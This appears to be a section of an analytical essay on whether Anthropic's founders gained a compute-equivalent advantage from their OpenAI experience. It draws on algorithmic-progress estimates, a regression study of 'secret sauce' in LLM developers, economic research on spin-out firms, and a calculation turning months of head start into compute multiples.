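The companies that started in 2023 benefited from methods that hardly existed in 2021. In Filan's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold each year. DeepSeek released V3 28 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen by a factor of 13, to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used twice that to train a model that was better than the original GPT-4. General progress could therefore explain most of the saving without any special talent at DeepSeek.

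The rate may be much higher for companies that are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, puts the expected fall in the compute needed at about twentyfold over the next year. The 80% range is 2 to 200, so the figure is little more than an informed guess. It also describes recent models, not those of 2021.

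Some of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer collects many answers from a leading model and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek, which used 800,000 examples to teach its R1 model's skills to smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on the MATH problems, compared with 97.3% for R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts compute several-fold but less than tenfold across a broad set of skills. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers.

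Anthropic's founders had much less to copy in early 2021. GPT-3 was available to paying customers, but nobody was selling an assistant whose answers were worth imitating.

Knowing that something works also helps laboratories reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, other laboratories built similar models within months. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. It also describes a small academic team that came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before the full method was public. Copying still takes trial and error. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the Chinese companies that follow the leaders most closely, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

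### What the statistics can separate

With so few companies, almost any explanation can survive. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A score can't go above 100%, so they converted each one to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), and fitted this equation:

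log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

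The researchers measured how much each factor improved the equation's fit, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in score, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%. In some of the smaller samples, the developer's share was as high as 34%.

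Dividing a developer effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. By this measure, Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as much. Most people in the field wouldn't rank them that way. Microsoft's multiple is probably so high largely because its small Phi models learned partly from text that OpenAI's models had written. Mertens and colleagues count the use of such "teacher models" as part of a company's secret sauce, so a high multiple needn't reflect its engineers' knowledge.

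The same conversion gives multiples of about 10 for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic. These are too unreliable to confirm that the parent and its spin-out are almost equally efficient, as one might expect. With the published margin of error, Anthropic's multiple could be anything from about 0.2 to nearly 400. Neither company discloses its compute, so the researchers had to use outside guesses.

Those guesses also affect the paper's best-known result, that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance among the best models of their time. For the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, Mertens and colleagues find that compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. They put GPT-4.5's compute at 10^27.6 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate, itself a guess from test scores, is 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a sixtieth of that. Using Epoch AI's figure and keeping the rest of the equation the same would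 reduce compute's contribution to about 1.5, or three-fifths of the gain. Compute still came out as the main cause of progress when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute was guesswork, so that finding is more certain than the size of compute's contribution.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but all research of this type faces the problem that the companies with the most compute also tend to hire the best people. If those companies also have better methods, an equation like this one will attribute some of the methods' effect to compute. Developer effects correct for part of the problem by comparing models from the same company, but they can't correct for a company whose skill and budget grew together, as Anthropic's did. The sample also starts in October 2022, after the period when the founders' experience was probably most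 valuable.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing up compute with DeepMind's. Google had published the first improvement and DeepMind the second, which corrected a mistake by two of Anthropic's founders. This evidence suggests that the biggest advances were open to any reader, although a study of known methods can't measure secret ones.

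The same research found that the gains were much smaller at small scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress it measured might be worth only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 that an earlier study had estimated for a decade of progress. A laboratory that can afford only small experiments may therefore never learn which methods improve large models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers also need compute to develop new methods and check that they work. By 2020 the people who later founded Anthropic had gained part of their experience from experiments that OpenAI paid for, on a scale that few outsiders could afford.

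### Spin-outs in other industries

Economists have studied spin-outs for decades, in industries where many more companies have had time to succeed or fail. In one of the best-known studies, published in 2004, Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues followed the makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997, using a trade publication's yearly industry records. They measured each company's technical knowledge by comparing how densely it could pack data onto a disk with the highest density anyone had achieved. They also recorded which companies were early to sell drives of a new size.

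Spin-outs from companies with better technology had better technology themselves and were more likely to survive. As a group, spin-outs also outlasted other new entrants. Companies that were strong both in technology and in opening up new markets produced fewer spin-outs than companies with only one of these strengths, perhaps because their employees could pursue good ideas without leaving.

Steven Klepper found a similar pattern among early American carmakers in work published in 2007. The leading companies had more spin-outs than others, and those spin-outs did better. In his account, people often left after disagreeing about what the company should do, which is close to how Anthropic's founders describe their own departure.

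A company may be harmed when employees leave to start a new one. Damon Phillips studied Silicon Valley law firms between 1946 and 1996 and found that a new firm was less likely to fail if its founders brought skills and resources from an old one, while the old firm became more likely to fail. OpenAI shows no obvious sign of such harm. Law firms depend on their partners' clients, and Anthropic's founders had no clients to take with them.

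Knowledge is hard to separate from talent in all these studies, because leading companies hire capable people who might have done well anywhere. The disk-drive study is the most persuasive because it measures the spin-outs' technology as well as their survival. Talent alone would not easily explain why a spin-out's technology depended on its parent's at the time the founders left. Still, nobody assigned engineers to employers at random, and a drive maker could start with far less money than it takes to train a large language model.

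### What a few saved months are worth

Experience mainly saves time, and a simple calculation converts time into compute. If the compute used for the leading models grows by a factor of g each year, a company that is m months ahead is where its rivals would otherwise be m months later. The advantage is then worth:

equivalent multiple of compute = g^(m/12)

In his interview with Filan, Sevilla discussed research that put growth in compute at four to five times a year. At the middle value of 4.5, saving six months is worth 4.5^0.5, or about 2.1, times the compute. This calculation is an illustration and doesn't measure Anthropic's lead. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth rate since 2020 at five times a year, with a 90% range of four to six.

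| Time saved | Growth of 4 times a year | 4.5 times | 5 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The number of months matters much more than the exact growth rate. Meta could have lost roughly two months at most to its preparations and failures on OPT-175B, which at the middle growth rate would be equivalent to only 1.3 times the compute.

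The advantage is larger if the experienced team also knows methods that its rivals will discover only six months later. At Sevilla's rate of threefold a year, those methods add a factor of about 1.7, which brings the six-month total to 3.7.

Converting time into compute has limits. A company that saves months still needs chips, and if it can't afford the next training run, it soon loses its lead. Epoch AI also dates models by their release, because outsiders seldom know when training began. Sevilla told Filan that models still inside the laboratories might be two to four times as large as the public ones, a difference equivalent to a head start of six months to nearly a year.

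An advantage of this size would be almost impossible to detect from outside. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% range for GPT-4's compute of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of more than five. Even a full year's head start, which amounts to 4.5 times the compute, would fit within that range.
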